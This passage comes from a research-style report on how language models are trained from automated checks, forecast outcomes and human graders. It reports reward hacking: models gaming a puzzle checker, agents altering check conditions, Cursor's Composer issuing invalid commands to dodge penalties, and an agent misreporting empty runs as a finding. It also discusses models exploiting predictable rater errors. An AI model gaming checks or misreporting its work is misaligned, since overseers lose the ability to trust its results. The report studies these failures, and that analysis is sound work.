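The leaks pushed training towards wrong programs. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed, every pass was false, so all the positive advantage went to wrong programs. Yet the share of false passes among rewarded programs did not grow. On the task with the largest persistent leak, all 55 programs with real mistakes were different, so the model had not settled on a single wrong program that passed. Most of the same wrong outputs already appeared in samples taken from the models before training. Zhang concludes that the weak tests failed to remove errors the model already made and did not introduce new ones.

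Runs of 800 steps with two other models also showed no growth. This is fairly strong evidence for one of the models, but the experiment on the other would have missed a rise of about four points more often than not.

These results seem to conflict with the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, where a verifier that accepted any answer containing "python" destroyed the model's accuracy. The difference is probably that a gap in an MBPP test suite affects only one task, so a wrong program that exploits it gets no reward on other tasks, whereas an answer containing "python" was rewarded on every sum. Zhu and Kang's wrong answer key did limited damage for the same reason.

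False passes should therefore do most harm when one habit triggers them across many tasks. This could happen with the voting function's error if hundreds of test suites all left out the edge of the range. "Greater than" would then pass wherever "at least" did, and training would not correct a model that tended to use "greater than". Zhang's experiment does not test this, because its leaks had no common cause that a model could learn to exploit. Developers who generate all their tests with one program may be more exposed, since a gap in that program's method will recur in every suite.

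A leak can also affect results on some tasks without changing the average. On 47 held-out tasks whose original suites were leaky, the group trained with the extra tests finished 1.6 points ahead. But five tasks accounted for 60% of that lead, and with the second model the same group finished 1.4 points behind. The average result is therefore much better supported than any claim about particular kinds of task.

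### How a reliable test can teach a bad habit

A check can work as designed and still reward the wrong thing. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Helff and colleagues with logic puzzles, in which a model sees examples and must find the rule that sorts them into classes. The checker tested only whether each example was put in the right class. Trained models learned to list the examples with their classes, which satisfies the checker without finding a rule. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard puzzles.

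The checker made no mistakes about the classes, so running it more carefully would not have helped. Its score and the models' success at finding rules began to diverge after about 250 steps. The two stayed close when the researchers instead used a verifier that tested whether an answer still held on logically equivalent versions of the puzzle. These versions changed the names, so a list of names failed the test but a real rule passed.

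Models that act as agents, using tools and files to complete a task, can also alter the conditions of the check instead of doing the work. In a comparison of 13 leading models, they did this on zero to 22.3% of tasks, depending on the model. Tighter restrictions on what the models could access cut the rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing their success at the tasks. Gupta and Joshi add that this behaviour takes hold most easily where rewards for honest work are scarce. The check therefore needs the most protection on the hardest tasks, where a model also has the most to learn.

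Even when every entry in an answer key is correct, the way answers are scored can encourage a model to state things it does not know. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models guess partly because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A guess therefore can never lower the score. A model that picks somebody's birthday at random has a one in 365 chance of earning a point, while a model that answers "I don't know" has none.

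Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold *t* and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, while "I don't know" stays at zero. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering. This is zero when *p* = *t* and positive only when *p* is higher, so answering pays only above the threshold. At *t* = 0.5 a wrong answer costs 1 point, at 0.75 it costs 3 and at 0.9 it costs 9. The random birthday, which was worth a little under the old rule, loses almost a full point on average at the lowest of these thresholds.

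School examinations have used the same idea. The American SAT used to subtract a quarter of a point for a wrong choice among five, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 20%, the chance that a blind guess is right. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to include the threshold, so that a model can answer only when its confidence is above it. They also want mainstream benchmarks to adopt the rule, because a separate test of honesty would have little effect if the others kept rewarding guesses.

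Penalizing wrong answers works directly on random errors, where the model is unsure, but does less for systematic ones. If a model has learned the knuckle myth and gives "yes" a probability of 70%, then with a threshold of 50% its expected gain from answering is 0.4 points. Because "yes" is wrong, it loses a point instead. The penalty cannot make a model abstain when its confidence is misplaced, and repeated misinformation produces that kind of confidence.

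Using the scores in training changes this. Suppose that seven of eight sampled answers are wrong and the eighth is "I don't know". Ordinary scoring gives all eight zero, so the model learns nothing. With a threshold of 50%, the wrong answers score −1 and "I don't know" has an advantage of +2.65. Training can then weaken a false belief even when the model never produces the correct answer. The model ends up answering "I don't know", which for many purposes is better than a wrong answer.

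A high threshold, however, reduces the advantage of a right answer over "I don't know". In a group with six wrong answers, one right answer and one "I don't know", a threshold of 50% gives advantages of +2.33 for the right answer and +0.90 for "I don't know". A threshold of 90% gives +1.85 and +1.61, because GRPO scales rewards by their spread within the group, and the large penalties make the difference between zero and one relatively small. If the model says "I don't know" more often than it finds the right answer, training could favour "I don't know" over answering. A developer could reduce the problem by starting with a low threshold and raising it as right answers become more common.

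One practical objection is that different users need different thresholds. Someone checking a drug dose may want 99%, while someone trying to remember a film title may be happy with 20%. Another is that a model that often declines to answer may lose users to one that guesses fluently, whatever the benchmarks reward. Stating the threshold in the question addresses the first objection but not the second.

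### Whether progress is fastest where answers can be checked

If automatic checks are a useful source of feedback, models should improve fastest on tasks that have them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but point out that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks where success is easy to verify. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

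*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a broader test at Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. Six recent models attempted tasks from the group's own work, and people graded the results by the standard for employees, which none of the models met. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The benchmarks, most of which are checked automatically, therefore did not capture a large difference in the quality of ordinary work.

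In an earlier round, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. When asked for a chart in Epoch's style and given many examples to follow, Fable 5.1 included too much information. A person can see at once that such a chart is cluttered, but it is hard to write a program that detects clutter.

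This is evidence of a gap, but weaker evidence that the gap is growing. In the October round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. If the November round is comparable, Anthropic's next version gained 17 points on hand-graded work within weeks and OpenAI's gained none. Two rounds cannot establish a trend, and the tasks may have changed between them, but a 17-point gain would be hard to reconcile with slow progress on open-ended work in general.

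The feedback available in training may not be the only cause of the gap. Hong and colleagues mention that developers sometimes train models for particular benchmarks, and that benchmarks tend to consist of tasks that are easy to grade. Both would raise scores on checkable tasks without a matching rise in ability. Benchmarks also give credit for each problem solved, whereas an employer may have to reject a report that is two-thirds right.

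Open-ended tasks also tend to need more context. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) judged the tasks in three benchmarks based on paid work to be well defined and fairly self-contained, unlike most jobs. A model may fail at real work because it is hard to find out what its colleagues want, and this would be hard even if a program could grade the result perfectly.

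The length of a task may also help explain why agents fail at it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October, the company's agents could complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but only 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Such code is relatively easy to check, since one can measure whether it runs and how fast. The agents' low success rate on it suggests that a task can be difficult even when its results are easy to check.

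The best evidence that checks speed up learning still comes from experiments. In the arithmetic study by Egashira and colleagues, changing only the checker made the difference between high accuracy and almost none. This shows what feedback can do on one narrow task, but not how much of the difference between coding and research judgement comes from feedback. To find out, researchers would need to train models on tasks of similar length and context, provide automatic checks for only some of the tasks, and grade all the results by hand.

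Some open-ended tasks also have parts that a program can check. In one of Epoch's pilot experiments, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Interpreting an experiment is open-ended work, but a simple program could have counted the empty answers and rejected the result.

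## Feedback from real-world outcomes

When a model forecasts an event, developers can wait and score the forecast against what happened. This gives them feedback on questions that a program cannot check as it can count empty answers, such as whether a ceasefire will hold or a drug will work. An election result does not depend on how often the training text predicted it or on what any grader believed, so outcomes ought to be free of the errors that models learn from people.

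### How to score a forecast

A single outcome is weak evidence of how good a forecast was. If a model correctly gives an event a 70% chance, the event still fails to happen three times in ten, and the forecast was just as good those times. Developers therefore ask the model for a probability and use a scoring rule that gives the true probability the best average score.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 0.7 costs 0.09 when the event happens and 0.49 when it does not, or 0.21 on average. A forecast of 1.0 costs nothing seven times in ten and a full point otherwise, or 0.30 on average. In general, if the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the average cost is

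*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

The term *p*(1 − *p*) comes from the randomness of the event, and no forecaster can avoid it. The other term is the penalty for misjudging the chance, and it is zero when *f* equals *p*. Because some events are more random than others, Brier scores are comparable only when they come from the same questions. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 on any set of yes-or-no questions, so 0.25 is a useful baseline.

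Average scores reliably identify the better forecaster only after many events. If each event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who always says 1.0 has a 70% chance of a better score than one who always says 0.7 after one event, a 15% chance after ten, and less than a 0.1% chance after a hundred. These figures assume that the events are independent. A hundred questions about the same election have related outcomes, so they provide an amount of evidence closer to that from one independent event than from a hundred.

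Some developers instead use the log score, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. This is the pretraining loss with its sign reversed, applied to events instead of text. Training on it moves the model's probabilities towards the frequencies of real events, rather than the frequencies in human writing that pretraining teaches.

### Training on resolved questions

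In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about what would happen after a given date. The model saw only news articles from before that date and made four forecasts per question. A separate language model, which could read later news, determined what had happened, and each forecast's log score was its reward. All the events came after the end of Qwen3's pretraining data, so the model could not have memorised the results.

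The training forecasts were dated from July 2024 to January 2025. Turtel and colleagues tested on later dates, using 500 more generated questions and 293 that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between the probabilities a model gave and how often the events happened.

| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, generated questions | Calibration error, generated questions |
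|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Same, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Same, trained on outcomes | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

Before training on outcomes, the model was barely better than a forecaster who always says 50%. Taking the median of seven forecasts hardly helped because the forecasts shared an error, which is also why a majority vote does not help on the knuckle question. Training on outcomes reduced the error and enabled the model to outperform one seven times its size.

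It is less clear whether the model learned more about the world or only to state better probabilities. A calibration error of 0.22 adds at least its square, about 0.05, to the Brier score. Rescaling the untrained model's probabilities could therefore, in principle, have achieved much of the 0.07 improvement on Metaculus.

In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of better searching from the effect of better use of evidence. They trained a model, GLM-4.5-Air, to search a dated news archive and forecast the same event on several dates before it resolved. Many questions had more than two possible outcomes, so the Brier scores sum the squared errors across all outcomes and range from 0 (perfect) to 2. Training lowered the score on new events from 0.731 to 0.626. They then saved the articles that the trained and untrained models had found, and had each model forecast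 from both sets without searching. Given the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one. Switching either model from the untrained model's articles to the trained model's improved its score by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from how the model used its evidence. Even with no articles, the trained model scored 0.035 better.

A result from a smaller model calls for more caution. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, October 2026) describes a model that uses 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 2,113 questions from the betting site Polymarket. The model could search the web, read pages and look up financial data, but could not see the odds. On 265 new questions it scored 0.254. Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger model that newer ones have since overtaken, scored 0.256 with the same tools.

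That is effectively a tie, and both models did slightly worse than if they had always said 50%. Afifi and colleagues scored any question a model declined to answer as 0.25, so a model that declined every question would have beaten all the models in the comparison. The betting odds did better, scoring 0.189. The questions were chosen to be hard, with odds between 10% and 90% on every one. Training did lower the small model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 and raise the share of questions it answered from 79% to nearly 100%. But the result is better evidence that a small model can learn from outcomes to match a large one than that either model could forecast these events.

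### How scaling the rewards distorts probabilities

GRPO usually divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group. On the knuckle question, this division affected only the size of the adjustments, because the right answer was always "no". With forecasts, it can also change the direction of the adjustments, because the forecast that scores best depends on the outcome.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a model forecasts 0.7 half the time and 0.9 the other half. If the event happens, the squared errors are 0.09 and 0.01, so 0.9 does better than average by 0.04. If it does not happen, the squared errors are 0.49 and 0.81, so 0.9 does worse than average by 0.16. The average advantage of forecasting 0.9 is 0.7 × 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.16 = −0.02, so training correctly moves the model towards 0.7.

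Dividing by the spread turns these advantages into +1 and −1. The average is now 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and training moves the model towards 0.9. The large penalty for confident mistakes, which is what keeps a forecaster honest, has disappeared. Ye and colleagues show that in large groups the distorted target for each outcome is proportional to its true probability divided by the spread of scores when that outcome occurs. Here the spreads are 0.04 and 0.16, so the model learns as if the chance were

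(0.7 / 0.04) / (0.7 / 0.04 + 0.3 / 0.16) = 0.90.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found that the usual form of GRPO makes forecasts of yes-or-no events overconfident. In a simulation, it drove forecasts to the highest available probability for every event with a chance above 50% and to the lowest for every event with a chance below 50%. When GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, the forecasts matched the true chances.

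Bereket and Leskovec also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict whether disrupting a given gene would strongly affect a cell, with results from CRISPR gene-editing experiments as the correct answers. Calibration error was 0.29 with the division and at most 0.04 without it. A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed this problem, because the models were right 67% to 68% of the time in either case when any probability above 50% counted as a yes.

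Ye and colleagues saw the same pattern in news forecasting. With the Brier score as the reward, the final model scored 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it, although roughly half of that gap came from answers in an unusable format. With the log score as the reward, such answers were rare in both runs, but the gap was just as large (0.779 against 0.687). When there are more than two outcomes, the division can also flatten the probabilities or shift them between outcomes, so adjusting for overconfidence afterwards may not correct them. The simpler solution is to subtract the group's average without dividing, as Turtel and colleagues did.

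### Later information in the training material

Training on past events avoids the wait for outcomes, but it only works if the model cannot look up the result. Many researchers rely on search engines' date filters to exclude later pages. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these filters on almost 400 resolved questions, with about a hundred pages for each. For 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page revealed the answer.

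Some of the pages had changed after publication. Others showed recent headlines beside an old article, such as a 2016 page about North Korean missiles with a snippet about a launch in December 2023. The dates on the pages were also unreliable, and one page dated 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. An omission can also be informative, as in a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 without mentioning a war.

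On 93 questions where the search had revealed the answer, a model scored 0.108 (lower is better) when it read the pages with the strongest leaks, 0.242 when it read only pages without leaks, and 0.244 when it read no pages. Legitimate search results therefore made almost no difference. This was one model on a selected set of questions, but it suggests that some of the apparent benefit of search in tests on past events comes from leaks.

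Even a partial leak can make a forecast look much more accurate. Zhang and Stadie (2026) point out in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that moving a forecast halfway from its leak-free value to the outcome cuts its Brier score by three quarters, because the score is a squared error. If an event happened and the forecast without the leak was 0.4, the score is 0.36. A leak that raises the forecast to 0.7 reduces the score to 0.09.

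Zhang and Stadie also show that the standard test for leaks does not work. The test compares a model's scores on events before and after the end of its training data, and better scores on the older events count as a sign of memorisation. They ran the same kind of comparison on five leading models, using only events that came after each model's training data ended. Four did better on the older events, although they could not have memorised any of the results. They did better because the world had changed less since their training data ended.

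In training, leaks would also reward a model for searching for pages that reveal the result. This would work on every question, like the word "python" in the arithmetic experiments, so the model could learn the habit and then fail on real forecasts. To prevent leaks, Afifi and colleagues blocked a list of sites, filtered out later dates and facts, and had a language model judge each remaining result. Such filters still let some later information through. *OracleProto* (2026) audited 10,000 filtered search results and found that 1.37% stated a fact from after the cutoff, though not necessarily the answer. If an agent read 20 results per question and these facts were evenly spread, about a quarter of the questions would include at least one leak.

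### Outcomes that arrive late

The surest protection is to ask about events that have not happened yet. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a system that does this every day. It generates about 2,000 questions from 72 websites, such as whether Dallas will reach a certain temperature, and keeps 500 of them. At eight in the evening, the model searches the web and makes its forecasts. The next evening, the system looks up the outcomes, scores the forecasts and trains the model on them. Over eight days, three small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters became more accurate and better calibrated. Some of this improvement may have come from learning to look up betting odds, because Han and colleagues did not block betting sites.

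Over five days, the system could not retrieve 35.65% of the outcomes on time, and it discarded those questions. Han and colleagues regard this mainly as a waste of effort and useful data, but it could also bias the training. Suppose there are 100 questions of the form "Will the companies announce a merger tomorrow?", and the answer is yes for 40 of them. An announcement makes news at once, but when there is none, the system may find nothing that confirms the answer is no. If it retrieves all 40 yeses but only 24 of the 60 noes, it keeps 64 questions, close to the share it actually kept, and 62.5% of those are yeses. The model would learn to predict 62.5% when the true rate is 40%, and training on more questions of this kind would only reinforce that estimate. Checking again a few days later would recover some of the missing noes.

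Delay also limits which errors outcomes can correct. Questions that resolve the next day can correct a model's errors about weather and share prices, but a claim that some habit causes arthritis may take decades to test. Using each outcome to score several forecasts helps a little. Ye and colleagues scored forecasts from three to ten dates against the same result, so 1,028 events supplied 3,965 training cases. Compared with training on one date per event, this improved the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead and by 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

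Waiting for outcomes creates another problem when the model keeps changing, because old outcomes reflect the behaviour of an old version. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding tool Cursor trains its model, Composer, on users' responses to the model's work. Users usually respond within an hour, and Cursor can release a new version every five hours, so most of the feedback is about the current model. Jackson and colleagues expect such timely feedback to become harder to get as agents take on longer tasks and users check on them less often, although users will then be judging finished pieces of work.

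### Outcomes that depend on someone's decision

An election result becomes known whatever a forecaster predicted, but many other outcomes can be observed only if someone takes a particular action. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where the court can't learn whether a defendant would return for trial unless the judge releases them. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem.

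The missing outcomes of jailed defendants matter because judges do not choose at random whom to release. Suppose a hundred defendants have identical records. Fifty have a relative who will bring them to court, and 10% of these would fail to appear. Half of the other fifty would fail to appear. If the judge knows about the relatives and releases only the first fifty, the recorded failure rate is 10%. A model trained on these outcomes, without information about the relatives, would estimate a 10% risk for all hundred. If the court then follows the model and releases them all, the failure rate is 30%. Every recorded outcome was correct, and recording more of them under the same judge would not have changed the estimate.

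The problem can get worse when a model's decisions determine its own training data. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small mathematical example in which a model accepts only one type of case, and every case of that type succeeds. Retraining on the accepted cases pushes the model's confidence to its upper limit, and the rejected cases never provide evidence against it.

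Medical researchers have long called a version of this problem verification bias. It arises because hospitals confirm diagnoses only in the patients they test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on detecting heart attacks from electrical recordings of the heart, cites evidence that uneven testing produces systematically biased training labels. If doctors test one group of patients less often, more of that group's heart attacks go unrecorded. A model that counts untested patients as healthy would then underestimate how often that group has heart attacks.

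The same assumption is more dangerous after a cardiac arrest, because when doctors withdraw life support, nobody finds out whether the patient would have recovered. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) reports that biomedical researchers routinely fill such gaps by assuming that the decision was right. A model trained on those labels learns to repeat the doctors' judgement, including any mistakes. In a follow-up, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), experts estimated what would have happened to these patients. Their estimates are probably better than the blanket assumption, but they are opinions and may share the original doctors' errors.

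Language models trained on deployment data can learn to avoid penalties by producing outputs that training discards. Cursor's model Composer works by issuing commands to other programs. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Forecasting systems need a similar rule. Han and colleagues, for example, give the lowest possible reward to an answer without a valid probability.

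Experiments can avoid the problem because researchers can choose what to test regardless of the result they expect. Large genetic screens, such as the one Bereket and Leskovec used, include results for genes that nobody expected to matter. Published research is more selective. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of research ideas with results on public leaderboards and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to predict which idea in each pair scored higher. It was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, a much larger but now dated model. But the leaderboards include only ideas that somebody tried and chose to report. A system that used such a model to filter hundreds of untested ideas would apply it to many that nobody would have published.

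### Predictions that change the outcome

Nobody acted on the model's predictions in the forecasting studies, but in a hospital a prediction may decide the treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a model that estimates survival for patients who might need ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. ECMO is expensive and risky, so a hospital might reasonably withhold it from patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. If the model puts stem-cell transplant patients below that threshold, they no longer receive ECMO, more of them die, and the new outcomes appear to confirm the prediction.

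Scoring the model would not reveal the harm. If 9% of these patients survived before and the model predicted 9%, its Brier score was 0.09 × 0.91, or about 0.08. If survival falls to 2% without the treatment and the retrained model predicts 2%, its score improves to about 0.02. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated both times, and the second score is better because the deaths are more predictable. If ECMO later improved enough to save many of these patients, the hospital would have no outcome data to show it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes this danger.

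Predictions can also defeat themselves. If a model warns that a bridge will fail and engineers repair it in time, the recorded outcome is that the bridge stood, and training on that outcome would discourage such warnings. In both cases the developer needs to know what would happen under each possible action. That usually requires a trial that assigns actions at random, or at least some cases in which people did not follow the model.

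### Accurate records of the wrong thing

Outcome data can be timely, complete and unaffected by the model, and still measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, programs of this type covered about 200 million people a year. The program was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it was trained to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year.

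The program predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. At the median risk score, later costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. The program did not use race as an input. A developer who checked its predictions against the recorded costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with measures of health instead, such as diagnoses, blood pressure and blood tests. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for extra care, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. This gap arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes for the lower spending, including barriers to reaching care and lower trust in the health system. Low spending made sick patients look healthy,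 and better predictions of cost would not have corrected the error.

The researchers estimated that closing the gap in health would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. That estimate relies on information about who later turned out to be ill, which isn't available when a forecast is made. To test the target itself more fairly, they trained new programs on the same hospital's data, changing only what the programs predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. The illness program was less suited to saving money, because the patients it ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost program. In further work, a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost removed most of the bias.

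Human review had not solved the problem. Doctors made many of the final enrolment decisions, and 19.2% of the patients enrolled in the program were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with the same scores had been chosen at random.

Companies that train models on users' behaviour face the same choice of target. Cursor measures, among other things, whether a user keeps the code that its model Composer wrote. Cursor's measures improved modestly after training on such signals, with edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code and 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. However, part of the reward depended on the edits themselves, so Composer could not lose points for code it had not written. It learned to ask the user questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

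Faster signals are usually further from what the developer wants. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes training a code-completion model on whether the user presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion. If the user does anything else, or waits ten seconds, the suggestion counts as rejected. The model is therefore trained against a long suggestion that a careful user takes twelve seconds to read. Most users would probably accept the voting function that checks for an age "greater than 18", because it looks right at a glance. The mistake would appear only when somebody who had just turned 18 tried to register, perhaps months later. A developer could follow a sample of accepted suggestions until such bugs appear, and compare acceptances with bugs as Obermeyer and colleagues compared costs with blood tests.

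## Feedback from human graders

Some work, such as a summary of a court case or advice on a quarrel with a friend, has no test, answer key or later outcome to score it against. Developers usually pay people to judge such work, or collect ratings from users. People are the most flexible source of feedback because they can give an opinion on almost any answer. They are also the source most likely to share a model's errors, because the model learned many of those errors from people's writing.

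### How grades become rewards

Graders most often compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. This avoids a problem with marks out of ten, where a strict grader's 6 may mean the same as a generous grader's 8. But a comparison does not show whether either answer is right. If both repeat the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, the grader still picks one, and training makes the model more likely to give that answer.

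No group of people could compare all the answers in a training run, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the graders' choices. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, which researchers call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several answers to each question, the reward model learns from these comparisons, and developers then use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

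A common formula links the scores to the choices. If answers A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the reward model predicts that a grader will prefer A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*))).

The gap between the scores is therefore the logarithm of the odds that a grader prefers A. If 70% of graders believe the knuckle myth, "yes" scores log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, more than "no". If 60% of graders correctly prefer "no", then "no" scores 0.41 more than "yes".

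A gap of 0.41 in favour of the truth may be too small to reverse the error if training includes a penalty for moving far from the starting model. After full training, the model's odds of giving the correct answer are its starting odds multiplied by e^(gap/λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the correct answer is "no" and the model starts with it at 30%, or odds of 0.43. With a gap of 0.41 and λ = 1, the odds rise to 0.64, a probability of 39%, so the most probable answer is still wrong. With λ = 0.25, the probability of "no" rises to 68%.

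The reward model also scores answers that nobody has graded, so it can apply graders' mistaken preferences to new cases. If graders tend to prefer confident answers to cautious ones, the reward model can learn that preference and apply it to medical questions that no grader saw. One grader's isolated mistake is less likely to affect other answers, because it isn't part of a pattern that the model could learn.

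Many developers now give graders a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. An expert can write one rubric for many graders, but has to assign the points carefully. Suppose a rubric for the knuckle question gives one point each for the right conclusion, a reason, clarity, politeness and completeness. A fluent answer that repeats the myth can score 4, while a blunt "no" scores 2. The expert can prevent this by making any answer with the wrong conclusion score zero. But if the expert believes the myth, every grader who follows the rubric will make the same mistake.

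For long solutions, graders can mark each step separately. This shows where a solution went wrong and avoids rewarding correct answers reached by faulty reasoning, but it gives graders more chances to err. The human step labels in PRM800K have a 20% error rate. If the mistakes were independent and equally likely on every step, 89% of flawless ten-step solutions would have at least one step marked wrong. A developer who rejected every solution with a step marked wrong would discard most of the good ones.

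### When more graders help

The usual remedy for unreliable graders is to ask several and take the majority verdict. The table gives the chance that the majority is right in three cases. In the first, each grader is right 70% of the time. In the second, a shared misconception means each is right only 30% of the time. In the third, each is right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest, so the average is again 70%. In all three cases, the graders' mistakes on any one question are independent.

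| Graders | Each right 70% of the time | Each right 30% of the time | Mixed questions, average 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 16% | 79% |
| 11 | 92% | 8% | 81% |
| 21 | 97% | 3% | 80% |

With five graders, the majority is right 84% of the time in the first case and 16% of the time in the second, and adding graders makes the second case worse. The mixed case is probably the most realistic. Adding graders improves accuracy there at first, but it levels off at about 80%, because the majority becomes nearly always right on the ordinary questions and nearly always wrong on the misconceptions. A developer who knew only that the average grader was right 70% of the time would expect the majority of 21 graders to be right 97% of the time.

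Majority voting also speeds up learning in whichever direction the graders already lean. A grader who accepts 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has a discrimination index of 0.4, and a majority vote of five such graders raises it to 0.67. On the misconception, voting lowers the index from −0.4 to −0.67.

Agreement among graders does not show whether they are mostly right or mostly wrong. Two independent graders who are each right 70% of the time agree on 58% of yes-or-no questions, because both are right on 49% and both are wrong on 9%. Two independent graders who are each right 30% of the time also agree on 58%. Graders who all believed the same myth would agree every time they were asked about it.

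### Whether models learn the raters' errors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A model that learns to predict their ratings perfectly must therefore also learn to predict their errors. If it then maximises the ratings, it will favour cases that people mistakenly rate highly. Yudkowsky expects the result to be fatal if the system is powerful enough.

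In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Eli Tyre asks John Wentworth why a reward that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction should be catastrophic. Wentworth replies that a small error everywhere would be tolerable, but that an approximation has to be roughly right in every situation, and in some situations human ratings are very far from what people want.

Optimising harder against the same human ratings can turn a rare mistake into the usual result. Suppose raters give every sound answer 8 out of 10, but one answer in a hundred has a hidden flaw that makes it look better, and they give it 9. A model that picks an answer at random picks a flawed one 1% of the time. A model that picks the highest-rated of 100 answers picks a flawed one 63% of the time, and with 500 answers this rises to 99%.

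One of Wentworth's milder, everyday examples is a theme park, where queues may take up 95% of a visitor's day but only 30% of their memory of it. A park that tried only to improve visitors' later ratings might add one spectacular ride and leave the queues as they were.

Tyre is not convinced that the problem is so severe, because training on ratings reinforces a mixture of what looks good and what is good, and some of what is good should survive. A very large and varied set of examples might also capture everything important about a concept such as happiness. Wentworth accepts that a model would probably learn a roughly human concept of happiness, even without ratings. They disagree about whether training on ratings would make the model act on that concept or on its prediction of what raters will approve.

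In a thought experiment by Paul Christiano, a system that labels videos receives a video of the words "I'll give you $100 if you classify this as an apple". A system that has learned what apples look like would not label this video an apple, but one that has learned to predict people's labels might. Both systems could give the same labels on ordinary videos, so good results there would not show which one a developer had trained.

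*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue between two invented characters, raised the objection that networks in experiments have learned to read digits from mostly wrong labels, so biased ratings might only slightly reduce performance. In the comments, Wentworth gave Yudkowsky's argument as the standard answer. Alex Turner, another AI researcher, replied that the evidence counted against Yudkowsky, citing the label experiments by Rolnick and colleagues and the weak-to-strong results described below. Turner claimed only that labelling mistakes are not an obvious cause of disaster, not that they are harmless.

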